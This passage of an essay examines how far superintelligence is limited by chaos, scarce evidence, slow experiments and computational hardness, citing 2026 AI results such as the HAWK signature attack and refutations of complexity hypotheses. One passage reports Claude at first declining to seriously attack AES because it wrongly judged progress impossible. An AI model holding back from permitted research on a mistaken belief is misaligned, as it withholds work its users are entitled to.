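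Even if the limit on detailed weather forecasts is 30 days, that is only about three times the range of today's forecasts. Detailed weather prediction therefore has much less room to improve than computing speed.

### Living with unpredictable weather

Forecasters can predict the weather more than two weeks ahead if they give up on details. They might predict that a region will have an unusually warm month, but not which days will be hot. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained an AI model to predict only the slowly changing parts of the weather, from two weeks to two months ahead. It roughly matched the leading conventional system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and beat it on several measures in weeks five and six. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) describes a model that was trained on more than 10,000 years of simulated weather and reached similar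 skill by forecasting in a single step.

Statistical prediction also has limits. Heninger and Johnson note that in some chaotic systems even the averages change unpredictably or depend on how the system started. AI models can also get the averages wrong. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI weather models for a simulated year each. Some produced impossible values, some drifted away from a realistic climate, and some stopped reproducing the seasons.

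Controlling the weather is much harder than controlling a pinball. A mature hurricane gives off heat at about 6 × 10^14 watts, more than a hundred times the world's rate of electricity generation, so nobody could stop one by force. A small, early push could in principle be enough. If its effects doubled every day, they would be about a thousand times larger after ten days. But an agent would have to measure the atmosphere precisely enough to know which push to make, and then keep correcting as other disturbances grew. AI Impacts calls the weather partly controllable, citing cloud seeding, in which aircraft release particles that encourage rain. An AI could do better without breaking any known law of physics, but it would need sensors and machines over a large part of the planet.

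Plans that work in any weather require much less forecasting. Dutch engineers designed some of their sea defences for a flood so severe that they expect it about once in 10,000 years. They needed to know roughly how often the sea reaches each height, but not the year the flood would come. Operators of a city's movable barrier need a forecast about a day ahead, which existing models can provide. An agent whose plan required clear skies over one city on a particular afternoon three months away could not rely on long-run frequencies or a day-ahead forecast, and greater intelligence would help it mainly by suggesting a different plan.

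## What cannot be learned without evidence, experiments and time

A weather forecaster knows the laws that govern the atmosphere and lacks only precise measurements. Scientists and inventors often have more to find out, such as which of two theories is true, what a new drug does in the body, or what a block of metal contains. Intelligence helps them draw conclusions from evidence, but someone has to collect the evidence, and that can take years.

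### Two theories that fit the same facts

A camera in a sealed room films an apple that falls with an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared. The room may stand on the Earth, or it may be inside a rocket in deep space whose engine accelerates it at the same rate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, gives the odds that an ideal reasoner should assign after seeing the film:

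odds after = odds before × P(film if Earth) / P(film if rocket),

where each P is the probability of getting that film if the theory is true. If both theories make the film equally likely, the fraction equals 1 and the odds stay the same. A reasoner who thought the Earth ten times as likely as the rocket beforehand will think it exactly ten times as likely afterwards. A million more films of the same kind would not change this, and neither would a million years of thought.

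Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, and better measurements often solve it. Two apples dropped a metre apart on the Earth both fall towards its centre, so they come about 0.16 micrometres closer together as they fall one metre. In the rocket they would stay the same distance apart. An instrument that could measure this difference would show whether the apples were on the Earth or in the rocket, and so would looking out of a window. The camera can't detect the difference, because each of its pixels covers an area thousands of times wider than that.

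Some pairs of rival theories predict the same result for every possible measurement, so no evidence could favour one over the other. This hardly matters to an inventor, because a machine that works according to one theory also works according to the other.

### The best possible learner

In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described how an ideal reasoner would predict a stream of data, written as a string of 0s and 1s. AIXI, the theoretical upper limit on intelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe, forms its beliefs the same way. The simplest version of the method, for a world without chance events, has four steps.

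1. Treat every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what is producing the data.
2. Give a program that is n bits long a starting weight of 2^-n, so that each extra bit halves the weight.
3. After each new bit of data, discard all the programs that predicted the opposite.
4. Guess the next bit by a weighted vote of the programs that remain.

Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the true data. If no program is the beginning of another, the starting weights add up to at most 1. Whenever the predictor guesses wrongly, it discards the programs that voted for the wrong answer, which held at least half of the remaining weight. After m mistakes, the total weight left is therefore at most 2^-m. The shortest correct program is never discarded and has weight 2^-K, so the predictor makes at most K mistakes, even if the data go on for ever.

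Solomonoff proved a similar result for worlds that contain chance. Let μ₁, μ₂ and so on be the true probabilities that each successive bit is a 1, and M₁, M₂ and so on the predictor's estimates. Then

E[(M₁ − μ₁)² + (M₂ − μ₂)² + …] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K ≈ 0.35 K,

where E means the average over all the ways chance events could turn out, and K is now the length of the shortest program that calculates the true probabilities. If K were 10,000 bits, the squared errors would add up to less than 3,500. Over a billion bits of data, the typical error would be about 0.2 percentage points.

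This guarantee is remarkable because the predictor starts with no knowledge of the world. But K has to cover everything that affects the data, including the position of each leaf in front of a camera, so it would be enormous for real observations. K also depends on the programming language. Translating between languages adds a fixed number of bits, which makes little difference in the long run but can matter a lot when data are scarce.

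The bound limits the total error but not when the errors happen. A predictor might be right for a century and then fail on the first telescope observations, because two theories that agree about everything on the ground can disagree about the planets. The bound also covers only the data the predictor receives, so it guarantees nothing about the results of experiments that nobody runs. The method, like AIXI, is uncomputable.

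AIXI chooses actions as well as making predictions, so it can gather data it lacks. Genewein and colleagues explain that it starts out very uncertain, explores when it expects the resulting knowledge to be useful later, and stops exploring once it is certain enough. So even an agent with unlimited computing power and no errors of reasoning would run experiments. A real superintelligence would have less computing power than AIXI and could not expect to need less evidence across all possible worlds, but it might need less in this one if its designers built in the right assumptions.

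### Three frames of a falling apple

The best-known claim about how much an AI could learn from very little evidence comes from a short story, *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008). It imagines a world where the average IQ is 140 and people as intelligent as Einstein are common. One night the stars begin to brighten or dim, one per second, and each change carries one bit of a message. After about seven weeks people have received 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte, which form a picture. Another picture arrives ten years later. Physicists work out that the pictures show objects in a world with five dimensions, and by the fifth picture they can predict almost exactly what they will see.

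Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. The theory would be a hypothesis under direct consideration, though perhaps less favoured than Newton's mechanics. He adds that the superintelligence might guess the theory from a single frame that showed how a blade of grass bends.

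He accepts that one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that a bit carries no information about anything it is entirely uncorrelated with. But he objects that people who hear of such limits assume they must be close to what humans achieve.

titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, replied in 2023 to a stronger version of the claim. In this version, three frames of an apple would lead a superintelligence to give Newton's law of gravity a high probability, and one frame of an apple and one of grass would make general relativity fairly likely. titotal admits that the passage can be read in other ways, but thinks that a theory matters only if the AI has learned enough to use it.

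Under Newton's law of gravitation, all masses attract each other, but a webcam would show no sign of this. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 3 × 10^-12 newtons, which would move each apple just over a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, which does not affect the argument.) A gentle breeze would push the apples billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a bar hanging from a thin wire, and a case that kept out draughts to detect such a force in 1798.

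The apple's fall has many possible explanations. The camera might be in an accelerating rocket, the ground might pull on everything equally, or objects might simply speed up unless something stops them. To explain the fall by Newton's law of gravity, the AI would have to suppose that an object more than 10^25 times as heavy as the apple lies mostly outside the picture. An AI that favors simple theories would have reason to prefer the other explanations.

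General relativity is harder still to detect. At the Earth's surface, its corrections to Newton's theory have a relative size of about

GM/(Rc²) ≈ 7 × 10^-10,

where G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. Suppose the webcam takes 30 frames a second and each pixel covers a millimetre. An apple that starts from rest falls 2.2 centimetres, or 22 pixels, between the first frame and the third. Relativity changes that distance by about 1.5 × 10^-11 metres, less than a fifth of the width of an atom and more than 60 million times smaller than a pixel. Even a perfect camera could not identify the cause of such a change from one fall, because very slightly weaker or stronger Newtonian gravity would have the same effect.

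So the AI could consider general relativity only as a prior hypothesis, for reasons other than the apple's motion. That is compatible with what Yudkowsky wrote. Solomonoff's method gives some weight to every computable theory before the first frame arrives, so being included does not set general relativity apart. If general relativity took 100 bits more to write down than a rival that fits the frames equally well, the odds against it would be about 10^30 to 1, and no number of similar frames would improve them.

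A better reply in Yudkowsky's defence is that a picture also contains colours, shadows and reflections, which might lead a superintelligence to a theory of light. The equations of electromagnetism contain a fixed speed of light, which conflicts with Newton's assumption that gravity acts instantly, and a theory of gravity that removes the conflict might look like Einstein's. Einstein followed a similar route. The main unexplained observation that his theory accounted for was a drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) per century. Astronomers had known about the drift since 1859 and Einstein explained it in 1915, so for 56 years scientists lacked the right idea rather than more data.

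That history supports Yudkowsky's wider point that people leave a lot of information unused, but it is weaker support for his webcam example. Einstein had precise measurements of electricity, magnetism and the planets, and nobody has shown that a few pictures of an apple could replace them. titotal also reveals that the apple and the grass in the post's illustrations are computer graphics, made with software that includes neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's. An AI that confidently inferred either theory from these pictures would have been wrong about what produced them.

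titotal grants that no real AI would have so little to go on. One that can read a physics textbook doesn't have to rediscover gravity. The dispute matters more for facts that appear in no textbook because nobody has measured them.

### Why calculation does not replace the laboratory

Knowing the laws of physics is only a start, as work in titotal's own field shows. The Schrödinger equation governs how electrons behave in ordinary materials, but it is hard to solve exactly because every electron affects all the others. If a physicist divides space into ten points in each of its three directions, a complete description of N electrons takes 10^(3N) numbers. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them, so describing them would take 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

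Physicists use approximations that give up some accuracy to save time. They often calculate a material's band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry a current. The band gap determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb. The simplest common method often gives less than half the true value. In tests from 2006, a better method called GW was still wrong by about 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide.

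More accurate methods take more computing time. The simple method's running time grows with the cube of the number of electrons, and GW's with the fourth power. If the simple method takes one minute for 100 electrons and GW takes 100 minutes, then for 1,000 electrons the simple method takes about 17 hours and GW about two years. For 10,000 electrons, the simple method takes about two years and GW about 19,000 years. An AI might well find better approximations, since nobody has proved a limit on how accurate a fast method can be.

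Even an exact solution would describe only an ideal material. Real samples contain impurities, which can matter even in tiny amounts. Adding one boron atom for every billion silicon atoms makes pure silicon conduct electricity about a thousand times better. An engineer cannot calculate how much boron is in a particular block from the laws of physics alone, because the laws allow any amount. Someone has to measure the block, or at least know how it was made. Learning the condition of a particular patient's liver or the locks on a particular building also requires this kind of evidence.

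Calculation is good at reducing the number of experiments needed. Physicists looking for a new material may start with thousands of candidates, reject most of them with a rough calculation, and use slower methods on the rest. They then make and test only the best few. titotal thinks an AI with the same information people had could have worked out the laws of physics much faster, but not without the experiments.

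### How far expertise can improve

Psychological research on how much people learn from experience gives some idea of what a better learner could do. Sotala reviewed this research in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), and divides expertise into recognising patterns and using them to simulate what will happen next.

Experts improve only if they find out whether they were right. Sotala cites a study in which weather forecasters, test pilots and chess masters performed well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts performed badly. Those in the first group do well because they face similar tasks repeatedly and soon learn the results. An intelligence analyst may never learn whether a judgement was correct, and the next case may have little in common with the last. An AI in the analyst's position would get just as little feedback.

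Where feedback exists, human predictions still seem to have plenty of room for improvement. Human experts typically simulate events with about three causal factors and six steps, while computer models can handle thousands of variables. In a large forecasting contest, the best amateurs were more accurate 300 days ahead than the other participants were 100 days ahead. Most of these top amateurs had no special knowledge of the subjects. Because they spent only a few hours a day on many questions, Sotala infers that they didn't consider vastly more factors than the others. If he is right, a modest improvement in method can greatly improve prediction.

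Some people also learn more from the same amount of experience. Sotala points to child prodigies and to a long-running American study of gifted children. Among participants in the top 1% of ability, 32% of the highest quarter later earned doctorates, compared with 20% of the lowest quarter. The figures for a permanent post at one of the 50 leading American universities were 3% and 0.4%. Family background and schooling may explain part of the gap, but the results show no point within the human range where more ability stops helping. Sotala sees no reason why it should stop helping just above that range, since brain size depends on things like the width of the birth canal, which have nothing to do with how useful intelligence is.

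The computer scientist Bill Hibbard argues that an AI would have to learn slowly, because knowledge comes from interacting with the world. Sotala replies that records can also provide feedback. Chess players spend more time predicting the moves in grandmasters' published games than playing opponents, and an AI could test its ideas about people against the huge number of conversations online. This is a good reply for subjects that people have already recorded, but it doesn't help with a molecule that nobody has made. Sotala also accepts that an AI can't check its own model of people without outside data.

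He concludes that prediction has real limits but that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence, perhaps quickly. Much of what he speculated about in mathematics has since happened. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that proved a result about the equations of fluid flow and wrote hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch.

### What limits the returns to intelligence

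In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, tried to forecast what would happen if AI systems were smarter than Nobel prizewinners and existed in millions of copies. He asked how much each further gain in intelligence would achieve when other things are scarce, and named five limiting factors.

| Factor | Example | What might loosen it |
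|---|---|---|
| The speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Tests on cells that replace tests on live animals |
| The need for data | Physicists have few results from energies beyond their colliders' reach | New instruments, such as a larger collider |
| Intrinsic complexity | Chaotic systems defeat detailed long-range prediction | Control and statistics, up to a point |
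| Constraints from humans | Laws on clinical trials, and reluctance to change habits | Better rules for trials |
| Physical laws | No signal can travel faster than light | Nothing |

Only the last factor is absolute. The others mostly slow an agent down, and Amodei expected intelligent agents to find ways around many of them in time. He rejected the idea that superior AI would transform the world within seconds or days, because building hardware and running biological experiments take time. But he also expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. That period would begin when sufficiently powerful AI arrived, which he wrote in January 2026 might be only one or two years away, as Fortune (2026) reported. It is too early to judge his main forecast.

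His narrower prediction, that experiments would hold back progress once thinking took little effort, has some support. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

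These are the scientists' own impressions, and the researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may attract frequent users of AI. Hall points out this weakness in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, and also reports that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but a biologist has to test a predicted protein function in a living system.

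Robots could speed up some of this work. But James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford University who builds virtual laboratories, told Hall that most experiments people can automate are still in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu told Gamble (2026) that tasks AI "may not yet be very good at" still hold discovery back. Some of these obstacles may disappear as AI and robots improve.

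Drug trials cause a delay that is harder to remove. In July 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company found with AI. Phase 3 is the last large test before approval. In an earlier trial, patients taking 60 milligrams a day could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks. The company gave the first Phase 3 patient a dose in September, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three or four years if all goes well.

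Some of that time is spent on paperwork, which better rules could reduce. But if doctors need to know how patients are doing after a year, even an AI that thought 10,000 times faster than a person would have to wait a year. Detecting rare side effects also requires many patients. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000, researchers must treat about 3,000 people. An AI could do without that many patients only if it already understood the body well enough to predict the side effect.

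Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming* is more hopeful. It argues that AI removes the limit on the number of researchers, because society can add AI researchers by building more chips, and they can work on many questions at once. This could greatly increase the number of discoveries each year without shortening any single trial.

### How few experiments would be enough

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would need few experiments. The end of *That Alien Message* illustrates the idea. The humans discover that they live in a simulation run by slow, rather dim aliens, whose world appears in the pictures. They read a handful of the aliens' physics papers and learn far more from the experiments they describe than the aliens did. They then trick one of the aliens into mixing some vials, and the contents assemble themselves into tiny working machines.

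In the story, all this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans. That speed difference of about 60 billion times is well beyond what the physics of computing makes plausible for a human-like mind. The story also assumes that the calculations are good enough for the vials to work. The story makes the idea vivid, but it is not evidence that a real superintelligence could do the same.

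Protein research offers better evidence. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape by experiment could take months or years. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes almost as accurately as laboratories measure them, so it replaced a huge number of experiments. But DeepMind had trained it on about 170,000 shapes that scientists had found by experiment over some 50 years. Both sides can cite this case, because the AI found a pattern that people had missed but needed a large stock of earlier results to do so.

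A calculation shows why the number of experiments matters more than the speed of thought. Suppose a project needs five years of thinking and ten rounds of experiments, each lasting six months and depending on the one before. A human team would take ten years. An AI that thought infinitely fast but needed all ten rounds would take five years. If it needed only two rounds, it would take one year. Amodei's forecast and Yudkowsky and Soares's reply differ mainly over how far the number of rounds can fall. Solomonoff's bound can't settle this because nobody knows how much relevant information existing data contain.

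Researchers could test how well AI systems predict the results of experiments that laboratories have finished but not yet published. If better systems predicted more and more of the results, including those that surprised the experimenters, much laboratory work would be avoidable. If their accuracy levelled off well short of perfect while they still improved at mathematics, the missing information would probably not be in the existing data. Researchers could also count how many rounds of experiments each new generation of AI needs to produce a working enzyme or battery material. The growing backlogs in Codreanu and colleagues' survey may mean that tests are unavoidable, or only that today's AI can't yet tell which of its many ideas are worth testing.

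How much evidence and time an AI needs also depends on the task and on how much failure it can accept. Computer code runs in seconds, so an AI can test thousands of versions in an afternoon, while a treatment for ageing may need decades of follow-up. A new medicine has to be safe for nearly everyone who takes it, so its makers need to test it on thousands of patients. An agent that could accept nine failures for every success could manage with far less evidence.

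## Problems that are too hard to compute

Some questions need no experiments, because whoever asks them already has all the relevant information. The distances between cities determine the shortest route through them, for example, but finding that route may take more steps than any computer could perform. Several writers have argued that this kind of difficulty will keep AI from becoming very powerful.

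### Running time, P and NP

Computer scientists judge a method by how its number of steps grows with the size of the input, n. Looking for one name in an unsorted list takes at most about n steps, comparing every name with every other takes about n², and trying every setting of n on-off switches takes 2^n. For n = 100, a computer doing a billion steps a second would take a hundred-thousandth of a second for n² steps and about 40 trillion years for 2^n.

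P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method solves within a fixed power of n steps, such as n² or n³, where n is the size of the input. NP is the class in which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, whether or not it can quickly find one. 3-SAT, for example, is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list. Each condition involves three variables, as in "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Checking one setting is quick, but there are 2^n settings. The travelling salesman problem is to decide whether a round trip through n cities can be shorter than a given length, and a computer can quickly check a proposed trip by adding up the distances.

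A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. 3-SAT, the travelling salesman problem and thousands of others are NP-hard. If any one of these has a fast method, they all do, and P = NP. Most computer scientists expect that none does, but nobody has proved it.

### Proved limits and assumed limits

Mathematicians have proved that some problems have no fast method of solution. The time hierarchy theorem of 1965 implies that some problem can be solved in about n³ steps on an input of length n, but not in about n². Its proof resembles the one for the halting problem. A program D reads the text of any program p, runs p on that text for about n² steps, and gives the opposite answer. This takes D at most about n³ steps. Any program that always finishes in about n² steps gives a different answer from D on its own text, so it can't solve the problem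 that D solves.

The theorem also leads to limits on more familiar problems. Perfect play in chess, extended to boards of any size, provably takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the board. Computers still beat every human player, because winning doesn't require perfect play.

A proof that a task takes a minimum number of steps covers only the methods it describes. A program that sorts a list of n items by comparing pairs needs at least about n log n comparisons. But a program that sorts whole numbers can put each one into a numbered bin, which takes only about n steps.

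Nobody has proved that there is no fast algorithm for the travelling salesman problem or for breaking modern encryption. People who call these problems hard are assuming that no such algorithm exists, which is known as a hardness assumption.

### The argument that hardness keeps AI weak

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam argued that an AI could not improve itself explosively because useful problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. Suppose designing a mind of intelligence N takes N² units of work. A human team of intelligence 1 builds an AI of intelligence 2, which does twice as much work as the team in the same time. That is enough to design a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.4, which is only 70% as intelligent as its designer.

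The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, reconstructs the general argument behind this and similar claims in eight steps.

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or worse.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. So the best agent can solve only slightly larger ones than the others.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
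5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So an AI that became the best agent would make little difference.
7. If each AI makes little difference, all AIs together make little difference.
8. So AI will have only small long-term effects.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but thinks each of the first five is questionable or false. Naam's own example is wrong for a simpler reason, which is that an AI can easily copy itself and so can always produce a mind 100% as intelligent as itself. It can also work for longer or use more computers, which Naam's calculation does not allow for.

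### Worst cases and near misses

Under the first premise, a task counts as hard if its worst cases are hard to solve perfectly. That standard can be misleading, as shown by the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The number of round trips through 85,900 cities has more than 386,000 digits, and the best known method with a guaranteed running time would take roughly 2^85,900 steps. Yet in 2006 researchers found a tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest. Their program ruled out huge groups of tours at once by calculating that every tour in a group must be longer than one it had already found. This approach works badly for some other arrangements of points.

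Researchers have also found a tour of 1,904,711 cities and towns around the world that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one. They know this without having found the shortest tour because they also calculated a length that no tour can beat. Their tour is about 7.5 million kilometres long, so the shortest would save at most about 3,600 kilometres. A superintelligence could barely shorten this tour, but only because existing software has already come so close to the minimum length, which does not depend on NP-hardness.

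Some problems are hard even to solve approximately. If every condition in a 3-SAT problem involves three different variables, setting the variables at random satisfies seven-eighths of the conditions on average. The computer scientist Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing any fixed improvement on seven-eighths is NP-hard, even when some setting satisfies every condition. Approximation helps even less with breaking encryption, because a nearly correct key is useless. Encryption designers also choose problems whose typical cases seem hard.

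### Speed and small advantages

The second and third premises hold for some running times but not others. The table shows what an agent gains from a computer a million times faster if its method stays the same.

| Steps needed for a problem of size n | Largest problem it can solve in the same time |
|---|---|
| n | 1,000,000 times as large |
| n² | 1,000 times as large |
| n³ | 100 times as large |
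| 2^n | Larger by 20 items |

The theory of NP-hardness ignores constant factors, such as how well a program is written and whether it runs on a specialised chip, which can easily make one program a thousand times faster than another. In a passage that Gwern quotes, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that if P ≠ NP, human brains are probably limited in the same way as machines. To defeat humanity, he says, robots would only need better rules of thumb than the ones people inherited from evolution, not the ability to solve every NP problem.

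Premises four and five are weakest where agents compete. Gwern compares a chess program from 2016, rated 3358, with Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882. The standard formula gives the program an expected score of 94% per game. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win a best-of-five match 99.8% of the time. But a gap of 476 points is a large advantage. An agent with a slight advantage, winning 55% of games, would still lose a 100-game match about one time in eight.

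Small gains can matter a lot to a business with thin margins. If a delivery company keeps 3% of its revenue as profit, cutting its costs by 1.5% raises its profit by about half. Advantages also compound, as Gwern says, but sometimes slowly. An investor who earns 8% a year instead of 7% has about 60% more money after 50 years, which is not enough to overwhelm a rival. How quickly an advantage grows depends on the contest, and complexity theory has no bearing on that.

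Even if one AI made little difference, a large number of them might. Training a human Go champion takes more than 15 years, but anyone with enough computers can copy a program that plays as well.

The argument therefore fails as a general claim about AI. A narrower version holds for tasks where typical cases take exponential time, only exact answers count, and nobody finds a better method. Cryptographers try to create such tasks.

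### Guessing a 256-bit key

A 256-bit key is a string of 256 zeros and ones, so there are 2^256 possible keys, or about 1.2 × 10^77. Suppose a computer at room temperature counts through them all and erases one bit at each step. At the Landauer limit this takes

2^256 × 2.9 × 10^-21 joules ≈ 3 × 10^56 joules.

The Sun will emit about 1.2 × 10^44 joules in its ten-billion-year life, so the count would use up the lifetime output of nearly three trillion Suns. Testing each key would take additional energy. For a 128-bit key, the same calculation gives about 10^18 joules, which the world's power stations generate in about three days. Real chips use far more energy per step, so 128-bit keys are safe from this kind of attack too.

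A reversible computer could count without erasing anything, so the laws of physics do not forbid trying every key, but they do make it very slow. By Lloyd's estimate, a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform at most about 10^40 operations per second. At that rate, a computer with the mass of the Earth would take about 60,000 years to spend one operation on each key.

But this assumes that the attacker tries the keys one at a time, which no law of physics requires. In the simplest newspaper cipher, each letter stands for another. There are about 4 × 10^26 ways to assign the letters, far too many to try by hand, yet people solve these puzzles because they know that E is common and Q is rare. Quantum computers offer a more general shortcut. Lov Grover showed in 1996 that one could find a 256-bit key in about 2^128 steps. Mathematicians have proved that no quantum method that only tests keys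 can do much better, but the proof doesn't cover attacks that exploit a pattern in the cipher itself.

### The attack on HAWK

In July 2026 an AI found such a pattern in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme (a way to prove who sent a message) designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review in a US government competition. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, working with one researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. The work cost roughly $100,000.

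HAWK hides its key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would help an attacker, but had not worked out whether an attacker could find one. Claude found one, which cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a key in the smallest version, HAWK-256, from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) gives the expected running time as three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. At the same speed, 2^64 steps would take about 28,000 years.

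The attack still takes exponential time, so the larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to break. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but remove much of the efficiency that made HAWK attractive. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. In Cryptography Engineering (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green finds it especially worrying that the attack combined tools specialists already knew and needed no fundamentally new mathematics.

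Anthropic also asked Claude to attack AES, the standard cipher that protects most internet traffic. At first Claude wouldn't seriously try, because it thought further progress was impossible. After a researcher told it to look for new ideas, it found an attack on a weakened version, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten, that was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones. The attack still takes about 2^89 operations and requires 2^105 messages encrypted with the victim's key, so it is no threat to anyone. Claude was wrong to think that attacks on the weakened cipher couldn't be improved, but the full cipher has remained secure for 25 years.

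### Three hardness assumptions fail

The first two assumptions to fall, in October 2026, concern problems taught in introductory courses. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method sorts the numbers and then, for each number a, looks for two others that add up to −a. It starts with one marker on the smallest number and one on the largest, then moves the lower marker up if the sum is too small or the upper one down if it is too large. That takes about n steps for each a, or about n² in all. The other problem, all-pairs shortest paths, is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. After decades of attempts, researchers had found only tiny improvements, and many assumed that nobody could lower either exponent.

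Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowered the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. Claude discovered the main algorithm and later checked the results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The two researchers simplified and strengthened the algorithm. It adapts a 1982 method for multiplying tables of numbers, skipping operations that contribute only to unneeded entries. The researchers had tried similar ideas with other formulas and failed.

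The practical gain is negligible. For a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1% less than n², and each step of the new method takes more work. The list would need about 2^1250 numbers for n^1.9992 to be half of n².

Earlier proofs had shown that certain restricted kinds of program could not beat n² or n³. Those proofs were correct, but they did not apply to the new algorithm because it is a different kind of program. Researchers had also used reductions, which are methods for turning one problem into another, to show that if 3SUM was hard, many other problems were hard too. The same reductions now turn one fast algorithm into faster algorithms for many problems.

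The third assumption was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It holds that there is some constant c > 0 such that every method for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an AI-generated refutation, a method that takes about

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps, where O means "up to a constant factor". The exponent grows more slowly than n, so it eventually falls below cn however small c is. Genewein and colleagues still call the refutations candidates. Lance Fortnow is firmer in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), where he considers the hypothesis dead and notes that OpenAI's proof comes with a version in Lean. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are helping to organise a review. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication,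 regret* (2026), Williams says he had doubted the hypothesis in public for years and feels vindicated, while Impagliazzo wishes a human had found the proof.

Nobody will use these methods on a real problem soon. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a problem must be before Anthropic's method beats the best existing ones. Even after his improvements, and with only one condition per variable, that takes about 2^420 conditions. The observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms, so nobody could write such a problem down.

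The refutation also doesn't help with much of NP. Fortnow explains that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. It does help with some other problems, such as Cluster Editing, the problem of deciding whether k changes are enough to split a network into separate groups whose members are all linked to each other. Researchers had used the hypothesis to rule out a method whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially in k, and *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) now provides one.

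Complexity theorists have already moved to a weaker assumption. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) revive a 1990 hypothesis that rules out methods taking 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 2^(n^0.99). They show that many results based on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) still hold under this one, with slightly smaller exponents. They also list even weaker assumptions to use if this one fails, ending with what to study if P = NP.

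### New limits, and P versus NP

AI systems also proved new limits in 2026. In early November, an AI system at the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much of its input a quantum computer has to read. Genewein and colleagues note that the proof is also in Lean. Suppose a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question after reading its input T times. The theorem implies that, for most random inputs, an ordinary computer can give nearly the same answer using at most some fixed power of T reads. An exponential saving in reads is therefore possible only for inputs with special structure. The theorem limits the saving in reads, not in total computing time, so a quantum computer might still be much faster at processing what it has read.

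Later that month, Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved a conjecture known as VP ≠ VNP. It concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables have many more terms, but computers can calculate the determinant quickly because so much cancels out. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that, by Anthropic's proof, no method that uses only addition and multiplication can calculate the permanent of an n × n table in fewer than about

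2^(c (log n)^(4/3))

steps, for some constant c > 0. This eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. The best known methods take about 2^n steps, so the true cost could lie anywhere in a wide range.

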